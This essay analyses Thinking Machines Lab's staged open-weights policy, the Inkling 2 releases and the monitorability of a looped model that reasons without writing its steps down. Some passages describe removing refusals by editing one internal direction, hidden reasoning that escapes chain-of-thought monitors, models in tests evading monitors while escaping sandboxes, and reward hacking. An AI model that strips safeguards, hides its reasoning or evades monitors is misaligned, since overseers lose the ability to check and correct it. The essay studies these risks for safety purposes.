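*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, posted on July 31, 2026, reports Thinking Machines Lab's tests of the first Inkling models and explains how the lab plans to decide on later releases. The lab first used this policy in November for Inkling 2 Small, which it hosted for about a week before publishing the weights. On November 20 it released Inkling 2 Mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop that does some of its reasoning without writing it down, along with a study of how this affects people's ability to monitor the model.

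### Is the model safe, and is the world ready?

Thinking Machines Lab regards open weights as a public good because they let many people build, inspect and correct AI models. Its main example of the danger in releasing them is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Nobody knows whether giving everyone such skills would help defenders more than attackers, so the lab concluded that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

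Before each release, the lab wants to answer two questions. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can get it, and what happens once someone removes its safeguards. The second is whether the world is ready for it, which depends on whether organizations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether defenders have good AI tools of their own.

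Under this policy, a model can become safer to release without changing, if hospitals and power companies fix the flaws it can exploit. The lab says it might then release weights it had held back. But the lab has little influence over hospitals' security, and it admits that it does not yet know how to measure readiness.

Its answer is to widen access in stages, choosing at each step "the most open option the evidence supports".

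| Kind of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Selected defenders | Finding weaknesses and patching systems before attackers have the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Direct access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model can become |
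| Monitored hosted use | The public | Seeing how people misuse the model while the lab can still cut them off |
| Open weights | Anyone | Full openness, with no way back |

The lab took the idea of early access for defenders from Anthropic, which first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organizations. Its example for hosted fine-tuning was the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defense research agency DARPA, with a model fine-tuned to find and fix software flaws. Users can do more harm with fine-tuning than with ordinary hosted use, but the provider can still watch the training and revoke access. Tinker, the lab's main product, offers this kind of access, so the policy also gives it a role in safety.

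The lab acknowledges that defenders need capable models to practice on, but that each group it admits may include people who misuse the model. Vetting reduces that risk but slows access, so defenders may end up learning about a model that is already out of date.

A hosted stage helps only if defenders use the time or the lab is willing to act on what it learns. Otherwise it just delays the same release. The lab rightly said that its stages need not end with open weights, but that principle requires a rule for when to stop.

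### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Safety tests detect dangerous abilities after training has produced them. The lab also wants to avoid producing some of them at all. It hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities depend on specific facts, and that a developer can withhold those facts during training. If so, a model could get smarter without gaining those abilities.

Biology is its main example. Much biological knowledge consists of experimental results, such as which reagents and conditions worked. A model learns these from particular documents and usually can't work them out by reasoning. If the developer removes those documents, the model should lose the dangerous knowledge and keep its other abilities.

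This would be especially valuable for open weights, because refusals are easy to remove. The lab cited research showing that people can remove them by changing a single direction in a model's internal numbers, and that much of the safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Removing refusals can't bring back facts that the model never learned, so an attacker would have to find the missing documents and train the model on them.

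Early evidence for filtering training data is encouraging. The lab cited 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, who filtered out documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models trained on the filtered data did worse on tests of harmful abilities but kept their unrelated abilities.

The lab gave two reasons for doubt. A model that reasons well enough might rederive what the developer removed, and the boundary between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too unclear for a filter to follow. A user can also get around the filter more simply, by pasting the missing documents into the prompt or letting the model search for them. The hypothesis is harder to apply to hacking, which draws heavily on the general programming skill that the lab's customers want.

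### No published rule for moving between stages

The lab called its July post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and listed what it had yet to decide:

- how strong the evidence must be before the lab widens access;
- how much weight to give to uncertainty;
- how much more capable or accessible a model must become before the lab pauses a release;
- how to measure whether the outside world is ready.

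In July, the lab promised a more detailed framework covering its evaluations, its criteria for access and its conditions for stopping. It does not appear to have published that framework by early December 2026, and it cited only its July post as its policy when it launched Inkling 2 Small in November. The lab set no deadline and four months is not long, but it released a much stronger generation of models in that time.

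Without the framework, the policy allows almost any decision. Two people could apply the July post in good faith to the same test results and disagree about whether to release the weights. The post is therefore only a partial contribution to the best-practices pledge, because it gives other developers stages they could adopt but no standard for moving between them.

### Grants for outside safety research

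On August 24, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab invited outsiders to work on some of these problems by offering grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. It also suggested a range of topics.

Some of the questions are about making a model safer to release. Could fine-tuning make a model much better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them? Could a filter find the hazardous documents in an enormous training set without discarding a lot of ordinary science? Could safety training survive later fine-tuning by attackers and by customers who weaken it accidentally?

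The lab also wants to know when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more broadly, as in Betley and colleagues' experiments on flawed code, and whether ordinary customer data could have the same effect. Another question is when models learn to earn rewards without doing the intended task, or to deceive the programs that monitor their reasoning.

The last group of topics covers how to estimate marginal risk, and how much danger an attacker can extract from a model with a given amount of time, data and effort. The lab wrote that existing work leaves the relation between the attacker's resources and the risk "poorly understood". Yet it relied on an estimate of this kind in July, when it concluded from its own refusal-free versions of Inkling that the weights were safe to publish. That conclusion may well be right, but the lab admits that the limits of the method behind it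 are not well known.

The legal terms make the grants less open than the announcement suggests. Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), grantees own their work and must publish it under an open license if they publish it at all. But if the work uses or builds on the lab's services or materials, or mentions the lab, grantees must send the lab a copy and wait for its "written approval" before publishing. Since the grant consists of credits for the lab's service, this rule probably covers nearly everything a grantee would write.

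Thinking Machines set no deadline for giving approval and no limits on its reasons for refusing. It may only want to protect its trade secrets and trademarks, and companies that sponsor university research often ask to review papers before publication. A review period of 30 or 60 days would serve that purpose without a veto. The restriction as written would let the lab block a paper showing that its safeguards fail. A researcher who wants full independence can avoid it by downloading Inkling's weights and paying for computing elsewhere, which is one advantage of open weights.

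The credits expire after 12 months, and the terms exclude most government employees, so staff at a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could not apply. The lab does not appear to have named any grantees or published any results by early December, though three months is a short time for research. Like the lab's earlier grants for research on live interaction, the credits do not supply the materials the lab promised in its research-materials pledge.

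### One week of hosted access for Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines first used its staged-release policy on November 5, 2026, when it launched Inkling 2 Small. The model has 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active at a time, and accepts text and images. The lab said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would initially keep the weights closed and offer the model through Tinker, where customers could use and fine-tune it.

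Customers could not download their fine-tuned checkpoints until the lab released the weights. Tinker normally lets customers export what they train, and the hosted stage would have had little effect if any customer could download a copy on the first day.

Thinking Machines said it intended to release the weights "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming", and did so about a week later. In July it had given no date for Inkling-Small, promising the weights "once that work is complete", and released them 15 days later.

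Announcing a release date before the tests are finished makes the tests a weaker check. Customers make plans, competitors take note, and a delay becomes embarrassing. The word "intended" left the lab free to postpone, and the testers may have been nearly finished. But the announcement makes it harder to tell whether the lab was waiting for the results or had already decided the model was safe.

A week is long enough to learn some things about a model, because evaluation companies now work very quickly. The day after the launch, Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported on swearing in the model's written reasoning, using 2,655 runs across 13 benchmarks. The model used one particular swear word 316 times in 50 runs, most of them long runs that failed, and two runaway runs accounted for 241 of those uses. The subject is trivial, but someone could search the same runs for signs of deception.

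A rule of thumb from statistics shows how much such a search could reveal. If an evaluator sees no example of a behavior in n independent runs, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about

3 ÷ n

For 2,655 runs, that is 0.11%, or about one run in 900. A week of hosted use should therefore reveal anything that happens fairly often in ordinary work, as well as crude abuse and the more obvious ways around the model's refusals. The lab had also let programmers try early versions in OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha, though it said the aim was to see how well the model coded.

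Other lessons take longer than a week. A defender who uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software has to report it, then wait for a fix and for people to install it, which can take months. Misuse can also be slow to appear. A skilled attacker who knows that the weights will be public next week has no reason to reveal anything on a service the lab can monitor, so a short stage with a known end date will mostly catch people who don't wait for the weights.

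The hosted week also carried out only part of the July plan, providing about seven days of monitored public use, the last safeguard before open weights. Any Tinker customer could use the model, so vetted defenders got no head start, and Tinker's ordinary API calls don't let safety researchers examine a model's internals.

A stage this short is easier to defend if the model adds little to what attackers already have. By the lab's own figures, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat Inkling 2 Small on four of the five coding and AI research tests where the lab listed scores for both. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points on its general index of AI capability. According to its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), releasing the weights would make the model the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. That matters to companies that avoid Chinese models,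 but criminals can use whichever model works best.

Even so, the model was a large step up for the lab. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 18 points higher than Inkling-Small on the same index and 46% on a test of automating office work, up from 5%. On a test of speeding up GPU programs, it solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The lab wrote in July that its approach to safety would have to change as its models neared the frontier. Another jump of this size would require a longer hosted stage and a published rule for ending it.

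### How Inkling 2 Mini reasons without writing

Fifteen days later the lab released Inkling 2 Mini, this time with open weights from the first day. It is much weaker than Inkling 2 Small (48.2% against 72.1% on DeepSWE, a coding test), so by the lab's marginal-risk reasoning it hardly needed a hosted stage. But its design raises a safety problem that comparing test scores doesn't reveal.

The problem concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. Later tokens can draw on cached results from earlier ones, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026)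 compares this to a person jotting down intermediate results while doing a hard math problem.

This limit happens to help safety, because a model that needs many steps to plan something harmful has to write some of them out, where a person or a monitoring program can read them. Monitorability is how well overseers can tell what a model is doing, and reading the chain of thought is one of the best ways to find out.

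Inkling 2 Mini loosens the limit. It is a looped transformer, which means that it runs some of its layers more than once and feeds their output back in as input. The model has 24 layers in four blocks of six, as described by Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*. The first and last blocks run once per token, and the two middle blocks run three times. Each token therefore passes through

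6 + (3 × 12) + 6 = 48

layers instead of 24. The model gets twice as many steps of computation before it has to write anything, without needing more memory for weights.

"Opaque serial depth", a concept from researchers at Google DeepMind, is a measure of this kind of hidden computation. It is roughly the longest chain of consecutive steps that a model can carry out without expressing any of them in readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains how to calculate it, in support of the organization's proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Thinking Machines Lab disclosed the number of layers and loops in Inkling 2 Mini, which is much of what an outsider would need for the calculation.

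Looping also saves money. The lab also tested an unlooped version, which was 7.5% cheaper to train but took 140% more computation to run at the same level of performance, Constantin reported. Let C be the computation for training the looped model and R the total computation that people later spend on running it. Looping adds 0.075C to the training bill and saves 1.4R in use, so it pays for itself once

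R > 0.075C ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.054C

The design saves computation overall once running the model has used about 5% as much as training it did. Any popular model would pass that point quickly. If the ratio holds for larger models, other companies have a strong commercial reason to copy the design, regardless of its effect on monitorability.

### What the lab measured

Alongside the product, the lab released a research version that lets users set the number of loops. Users can test how this number affects the model's behavior, because nothing else changes, including the weights. Comparisons between separately trained models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in many ways that could affect their behavior.

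The lab's main measurement was how hard a problem the model can solve without written reasoning. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that this "time horizon" rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three.

The seconds refer to how long a problem takes a person, not the model. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers describe one way to measure such a horizon. They establish how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, make the model answer without a chain of thought, and estimate the length at which it solves half the questions. Where they had no human times, they had an AI model estimate them. A simple curve for such data is

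chance of solving = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time the question takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as questions get longer. With k = 1, a model with a horizon of 16 seconds would solve 30% of the questions that take a person 37 seconds. Raising the horizon to 37 seconds would increase that to 50%.

The 37-second horizon is reassuring because nobody can plan a serious crime in that time. It is less reassuring that two extra passes multiplied the horizon by 2.3, since the same ratio would take a stronger model from ten minutes to 23. It is unknown whether the ratio would hold at that scale, because the lab measured it on a small model.

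The lab also found that the model kept improving on a test of step-by-step reasoning with up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. Someone with the weights may therefore be able to increase hidden reasoning by changing a setting, without retraining. In Inkling 2 Mini's layout, ten loops would send each token through 132 layers.

Extra passes improved the model's use of long texts but not its factual knowledge. Thinking Machines explained that knowledge depends mostly on the number of weights. Looping is therefore unlikely to give a small model the specialized facts it would need to help with a biological weapon, but it could do more for tasks that depend on planning.

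As the lab added loops, the chain of thought grew shorter but stayed legible. The lab also tested whether the model would sabotage tasks while working as an agent, and found no upward trend with more loops.

### Legible reasoning can still be incomplete

The finding about legibility means that the model did not drift into private shorthand or nonsense that only it could use. But a clear text can still leave out an important step. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It could write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408, or it could write only "17 × 24 = 408". Both are legible, but the second doesn't show how the model got the answer. This omission is harmless in arithmetic, but when an agent deletes a log file, the missing step may be its reason for doing so.

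OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that the company's models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer and wrote longer chains of thought. A design that shortens the chain could make models harder to monitor. This inference isn't certain, because OpenAI varied how long its models reasoned, not how many loops they ran, and some of the text that looping removes may be padding. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's results, does warn that monitorability may be fragile when training methods change or models grow.

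The alternatives to reading the chain of thought are weaker. OpenAI found that a monitor that sees only a model's actions and final answers does far worse than one that reads its reasoning. A year or so later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published twelve days after Inkling 2 Mini came out, reported that when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, newer models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

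Researchers could instead try to read the hidden steps directly from the loops. A probe is a small program trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal numbers, and researchers can insert one after every pass of a looped model. Fatima tried this in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, using a looped model with 2.3 million weights. She planted a clue in the input that let the model earn its reward without doing the task, then trained probes to detect this shortcut. They worked perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before it had learned the shortcut and probes that saw only the input. All of them had detected the clue in the input, so they revealed nothing about the model's reasoning. The result is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that a probe can easily seem to detect a model's reasoning when it is only detecting something in the input.

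### Research tool or advertisement?

Looped models were already controversial when the lab released one. In early September, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a looping technique called recurrent depth. Hashim quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

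The best argument for the lab's release is that it lets outsiders study the problem. They can't add loops to OpenAI's models and measure the effect, but with the research version of Inkling 2 Mini they can repeat the lab's measurements, try harder tests of sabotage and look for hidden reasoning inside the loops. They can also check the lab's conclusions, which they could not do for the dangerous-capability tests of the first Inkling models.

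A small model is also the right place to start. If looping turns out to hide something important, it is better to learn this from a model that struggles with half of a coding test than from one that runs a company's computers. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes good methods for studying hidden reasoning more urgent.

However, the lab released a product as well as an experiment. Its announcement begins with speed, coding scores and a flight simulator that the model built on a laptop during a flight. Competitors could also learn from it how much computation looping can save. The lab could have released only the research version, which would still have revealed the design without putting a looped model into everyday use or giving the lab a commercial interest in the technique.

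The claim that looping was coming anyway is fair, since researchers had published looped transformers by 2025 and the reports about Astra had made the idea famous. But it has the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument for open weights. Many small steps, each harmless compared with the last, could together deprive the industry of one of its best means of oversight.

The lab met the standard that safety researchers had proposed. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommended that developers of frontier models consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, but did not call for a ban. Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect before release, published both the favorable and unfavorable results, and supplied a model for checking them. By that standard, it behaved better than a company whose design choices become public through the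 press.

The release also serves the purpose of the research-materials pledge better than anything the lab had shared before, because the lab made the research version specifically to study a question about oversight. Weights don't strictly satisfy the pledge, but these are more useful to alignment researchers than another general training tool.

The release was probably worthwhile, because Inkling 2 Mini is too weak for its hidden reasoning to be very dangerous and the research version is hard to replace. That judgment would change for a larger looped model, where the savings would be bigger, the model could do more in its hidden reasoning, and a merely legible chain of thought would be much less reassuring. The lab could prepare by adding a monitorability test to its promised release framework and specifying what result would keep the weights closed.

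## Whether openness about infrastructure is evidence of safety commitment

Thinking Machines Lab has published more about infrastructure than about making models behave safely. Admirers of the infrastructure work could conclude that it makes AI safer and that a lab which publishes it must care about safety, two claims that are easy to confuse.

Publishing infrastructure research can help safety work without showing that the lab is committed to safety. Chipmakers sell safety researchers the GPUs they depend on, but people don't generally take those sales as a sign of concern for safety. A lab that worries a great deal about safety could also publish a method that ends up helping attackers more than defenders. People can judge whether the research helps safety by looking at who uses it and what for, but to judge the lab's commitment they have to ask why else it might have published the research.

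### Does infrastructure research make AI safer?

Some of the lab's work clearly helps safety researchers. Repeatable outputs make evaluations easier to check, and cheap fine-tuning lets small groups run more experiments. The wider effect of publishing such work is harder to judge.

The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that different kinds of openness have different effects. He thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good. Openness about source code and scientific ideas could make the race to build advanced AI closer, because labs with the same algorithms differ only in their computing power and data. If an otherwise finished system needed six more months of safety work, a lab with a year's lead could do the work and stay ahead, but a lab with a month's lead would have to choose between doing the work and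 keeping its lead.

Bostrom also expects safety research to be fairly open regardless, so a general rise in openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. But he expects small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the pace of AI, and a few blog posts about rounding errors and adapters add very little openness. Their direct benefit to researchers probably outweighs any effect on the AI race.

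Oddly, the lab has been most open about infrastructure, where Bostrom is least sure that openness helps in the long run. It has been less open about its goals for its models, since it keeps its model spec private.

### What commitment means

A lab is committed to safety if it is willing to give up other things it wants, such as revenue, speed or prestige, when they conflict with safety. Such a lab may still profit from its reputation for safety. A lab that tests its models because banks won't buy them otherwise is doing something useful, but its testing isn't evidence of what it would do if testing lost it customers.

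Commitment to safety comes in degrees. A lab might accept a month's delay for safety but not a year's. The examples below treat commitment as yes-or-no only to simplify the arithmetic.

A company's own statements don't settle whether its openness about infrastructure is evidence of safety commitment. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a declaration of good intent is a signal of good intent only if the companies that make such declarations reliably behave well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies with the help of an expert panel, found that they often don't. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, it reported, leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

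### Evidence as a ratio

An act is evidence of commitment if a committed lab is more likely to do it than an uncommitted one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance that a committed lab does it ÷ chance that an uncommitted lab does it)

The odds are the chance that the lab is committed divided by the chance that it isn't. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts out 30% sure that a lab is committed, which gives odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Suppose also that 70% of committed labs would publish infrastructure research, and so would 50% of uncommitted ones. After seeing the posts, the observer's odds are

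0.43 × (0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 0.60

which is a probability of 0.60 ÷ 1.60, or about 38%. Now suppose the lab instead delays a release for outside testing, which 60% of committed labs would do but only 20% of uncommitted ones. The odds become

0.43 × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 1.29

or about 56%. In this example committed labs are less likely to delay a release than to publish posts. The delay is still much better evidence, because uncommitted labs seldom do it.

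The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Act | Belief before | Chance if committed | Chance if uncommitted | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure posts | 30% | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| Infrastructure posts | 30% | 70% | 65% | 32% |
| Infrastructure posts | 30% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Infrastructure posts | 30% | 50% | 70% | 23% |
| Infrastructure posts | 60% | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Delay for outside testing | 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
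| Delay for outside testing | 30% | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| Delay for outside testing | 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% |

In the fourth row, posts lower the observer's belief. This is plausible because a lab might keep its training methods secret out of fear of a race. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people within the AI safety community disagreed about how open AI research should be, so a committed lab has no standard openness policy to follow.

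The row with a 45% chance fits Thinking Machines Lab's November release better than the 20% row, because the release's hosted stage lasted about a week and a lab with no commitment to safety could easily wait that long.

If the posts are evidence that the lab is committed to safety, silence is evidence against it. With the original numbers, 30% of committed labs and 50% of uncommitted ones would publish nothing, so silence would lower the probability that a lab is committed from 30% to about 20%. An observer who became more confident in the lab's commitment after its four posts in autumn 2025 should have become slightly less confident during the 28-week gap that followed. Anyone who thinks the gap revealed almost nothing about commitment should also give the posts little weight.

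An observer can also easily count the same evidence twice. The four posts largely follow from one decision to run a research blog, so they are not independent of one another even once the lab's commitment is known. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 for each post would treat them as independent and raise the observer's belief from 30% to 62%, higher than after the delay. Suppose instead that after the first post, the chance of each further one is 90% for a committed lab and 88% for an uncommitted lab. Three more posts then raise the observer's belief only from 38% to 39%.

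For the same reason, the code library that came with the first post adds little evidence of safety commitment. The lab's account of Inkling's safety tests also adds little once an observer has credited the lab for running them.

### Why the cost of a signal matters

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act can reveal something that people can't observe directly. His example was education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can indicate ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find it easier to complete. The degree separates the two groups when

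cost to able students < gain from seeming able < cost to less able students

The same condition applies to AI labs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth $20 million to a lab in recruits and customers. Writing up infrastructure research costs any lab $1 million, so committed and uncommitted labs both do it, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Holding a model back for three months of testing costs $30 million in sales, which is more than the reputation is worth, so an uncommitted lab won't do it. A committed lab also cares about the harm that testing might prevent. If it values preventing that harm at $15 million, its net cost is $15 million, which is less than the reputation is worth, so it delays the release.

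To distinguish the two labs, the act has to be more expensive for the one that doesn't care about safety, not just expensive for both. If the reputation were worth $40 million, both labs would hold the model back, and the delay would no longer show which one cares.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from a policy research center at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. CSET lists four ways in which the cost can arise:

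| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

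The lab's infrastructure posts come closest to reducible costs, which are borne up front but can be recovered later. Its researchers spent time on the posts, and the lab makes up for that time if the posts attract staff and customers. The sooner it does, the weaker the posts are as evidence of a commitment to safety.

The lab's founding pledges use the phrase "we plan to", which leaves it plenty of room to back out. Firmer wording might not have helped much, because a company that writes its own promise can also rewrite it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

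Rosenstock describes two further problems. A company can send easy signals without changing its behavior, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with staying in business. And once people start rewarding a signal, companies have a reason to produce it without the conduct it used to indicate. If customers began choosing AI labs by the number of outside testers listed in their announcements, labs would soon list more testers, but the tests wouldn't necessarily improve.

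### The case for counting the posts

The most persuasive argument in the lab's favor is that researchers who are used to publishing their methods, weaknesses included, may object when their employer wants to hide a safety problem. In its early posts, the lab reported that its first deterministic kernels were slow and that LoRA did badly with large batches. A lab can honestly report a risk and still take it, so this candor doesn't show a commitment to safety, but it does make the lab's later statements about safety easier to believe.

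If the habit argument is right, openness about infrastructure should have carried over to safety once the lab had its own models. It carried over only partly, because the lab was open about its looped model but withheld Inkling's dangerous-capability scores.

A second argument is that openness exposes the lab to outside scrutiny. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urges AI developers to make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements that people can weigh using evidence and arguments. The paper points out that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety rather than a manufacturer's publicity.

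The post on nondeterminism meets this standard well. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run the lab's code and check whether 1,000 answers are identical. The lab's claim about Inkling's marginal risk is much harder to check without those scores. Outsiders can therefore scrutinize the lab's kernels and training methods better than its judgment about what is safe to release.

The third argument is that the lab gave safety researchers such as Redwood Research tools they needed. This supports the claim that the lab's openness helps safety research. It is evidence of the lab's motives only if the lab chose its topics with safety researchers in mind, and the posts give little sign of that. The distillation post, for example, did not include a refusal test.

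### Recruiting, reputation and advertising

The lab had good commercial reasons to publish, including recruiting. Bostrom observes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because publication builds their reputations, and that the most talented young researchers have the most to gain. He calls this reason for openness "quite independent of any altruistic concern". That motive fits a startup that was competing with Meta and OpenAI for staff. Each 2025 post on the Thinking Machines Lab blog carries a lead researcher's name, and the lab's founding statement ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

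Thinking Machines also had a reputational reason to publish. It had no model of its own on the market for 17 months after its launch, though investors valued it at billions of dollars. During that time, its posts were some of the best public evidence that its staff were as good as it said. When it launched Inkling, the lab listed its published research among its achievements, alongside Tinker and the interaction model.

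The clearest commercial motive is advertising. The lab published its LoRA post on September 29, 2025, and launched Tinker two days later. Tinker offers only LoRA, so a customer who believed LoRA was much worse than full fine-tuning would have had little reason to use Tinker. Bostrom notes that a software company may give away a program to increase demand for the support it sells. The distillation post, which includes recipes for Tinker, fits this pattern too.

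Outsiders confirmed the main LoRA results, and the lab's advertising motive is no reason to doubt them. That motive explains the timing and perhaps the choice of subject, but it accounts for only half of the 2025 posts. The theoretical work on modular manifolds and the post on nondeterminism did not promote anything the lab was about to sell, though both would have appealed to potential recruits.

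Defenders of the lab can reply that motives mix, since a committed lab also has to hire people and find customers. That is true, but it doesn't rescue the posts as evidence. Suppose recruiting, reputation and advertising would each be enough to make a lab publish 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is enough is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

A committed lab has the same three reasons. Suppose it also has a safety motive that would be enough by itself 40% of the time. Its chance of publishing is

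1 − (0.8³ × 0.6) = 69%

These are nearly the same as the 50% and 70% in the first example, and the posts again raise belief from 30% to about 38%. If each commercial reason is instead enough 50% of the time, the two chances become 88% and 93%, and belief rises only to 31%. The safety motive is as strong as before, but it now makes little difference to whether the lab publishes.

The LoRA post, published two days before a product launch, is closer to the second case, while the theoretical post on manifolds may be closer to the first.

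If labs committed to safety are about as likely to publish such posts as other labs are, critics should not treat the posts as evidence against the lab either. An observer should keep roughly the belief they started with about its commitment.

Some of the lab's other generous acts have similar commercial explanations. Open weights attract customers who want to train a model on private data and run it on their own machines, and Axios noted that Palantir's chief executive had complained on television about the cost of closed models. The lab's safety grants consist of credits for its product, Tinker, so they cost the lab only the computing and bring in new users. The grants are still somewhat better evidence of safety commitment than the infrastructure posts, because a lab that wanted only future customers would more naturally give the credits to startups.

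### Better evidence of commitment

Some acts would separate committed labs from uncommitted ones more clearly, though a determined company could imitate each of them.

| Act | Why an uncommitted lab would avoid it | How a lab could imitate it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Binding thresholds: test results that stop a release, with an outsider able to enforce them | It might have to cancel a finished product | Set the threshold where no model will reach it, or keep the power to change it |
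| Full reports by outside testers, published without the lab's approval | It can't choose which findings to reveal | Hire lenient testers, or give them very little time |
| Published incidents, including misuse of its services and failures of its safeguards | Competitors that publish nothing look safer | Report only minor cases, or ones it has already fixed |
| A release withheld at a cost | It loses sales and may lose its lead | Withhold a model that it couldn't have sold anyway |

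By early December 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had brought in outside testers but summarized their findings itself. It had also delayed downloadable weights by a week or two while already selling access to the models. It has promised to publish "stop conditions" for releases, which would be stronger evidence of a commitment to safety if someone outside the lab could hold it to them.

The Future of Life Institute asks for something similar from larger companies. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group and make its safety thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside. The institute also credits OpenAI with reporting regularly on how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers share incidents, including through joint channels. If companies report together, one that admits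 a problem is less likely to look worse than the others.

Even a withheld release can be ambiguous evidence of safety commitment. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude and chose not to launch it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the decision clearly hurt its business because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used this delay as an example of a costly signal, and thought it worked better than the system card, a long document on risks and tests, that OpenAI published with GPT-4.

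The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Marcus saw this as publicity. He objected that Anthropic soon added some guardrails and put the model on sale, and he compared the episode to OpenAI's partial withholding of GPT-2 in 2019. Fable 5, the successor with safeguards, became available to the public in June.

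In Spence's terms, Marcus claims that the reputation was worth more than the lost sales, so a company not committed to safety would have done the same. Outsiders can't see either figure. A long delay that attracted little attention would be easier to interpret, but outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

### Independent ratings

No major independent index of AI safety appears to rate Thinking Machines Lab. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition, still the latest on its website in early December, grades nine companies, from Anthropic (C+) to Mistral (F). The institute chose them mainly for having the most capable models, based partly on a leaderboard from April 11. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six weeks before Inkling came out.

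Two other projects have a narrower scope. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, but Thinking Machines Lab has not yet published the full framework it promised. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, was last updated in September 2025, before Tinker opened.

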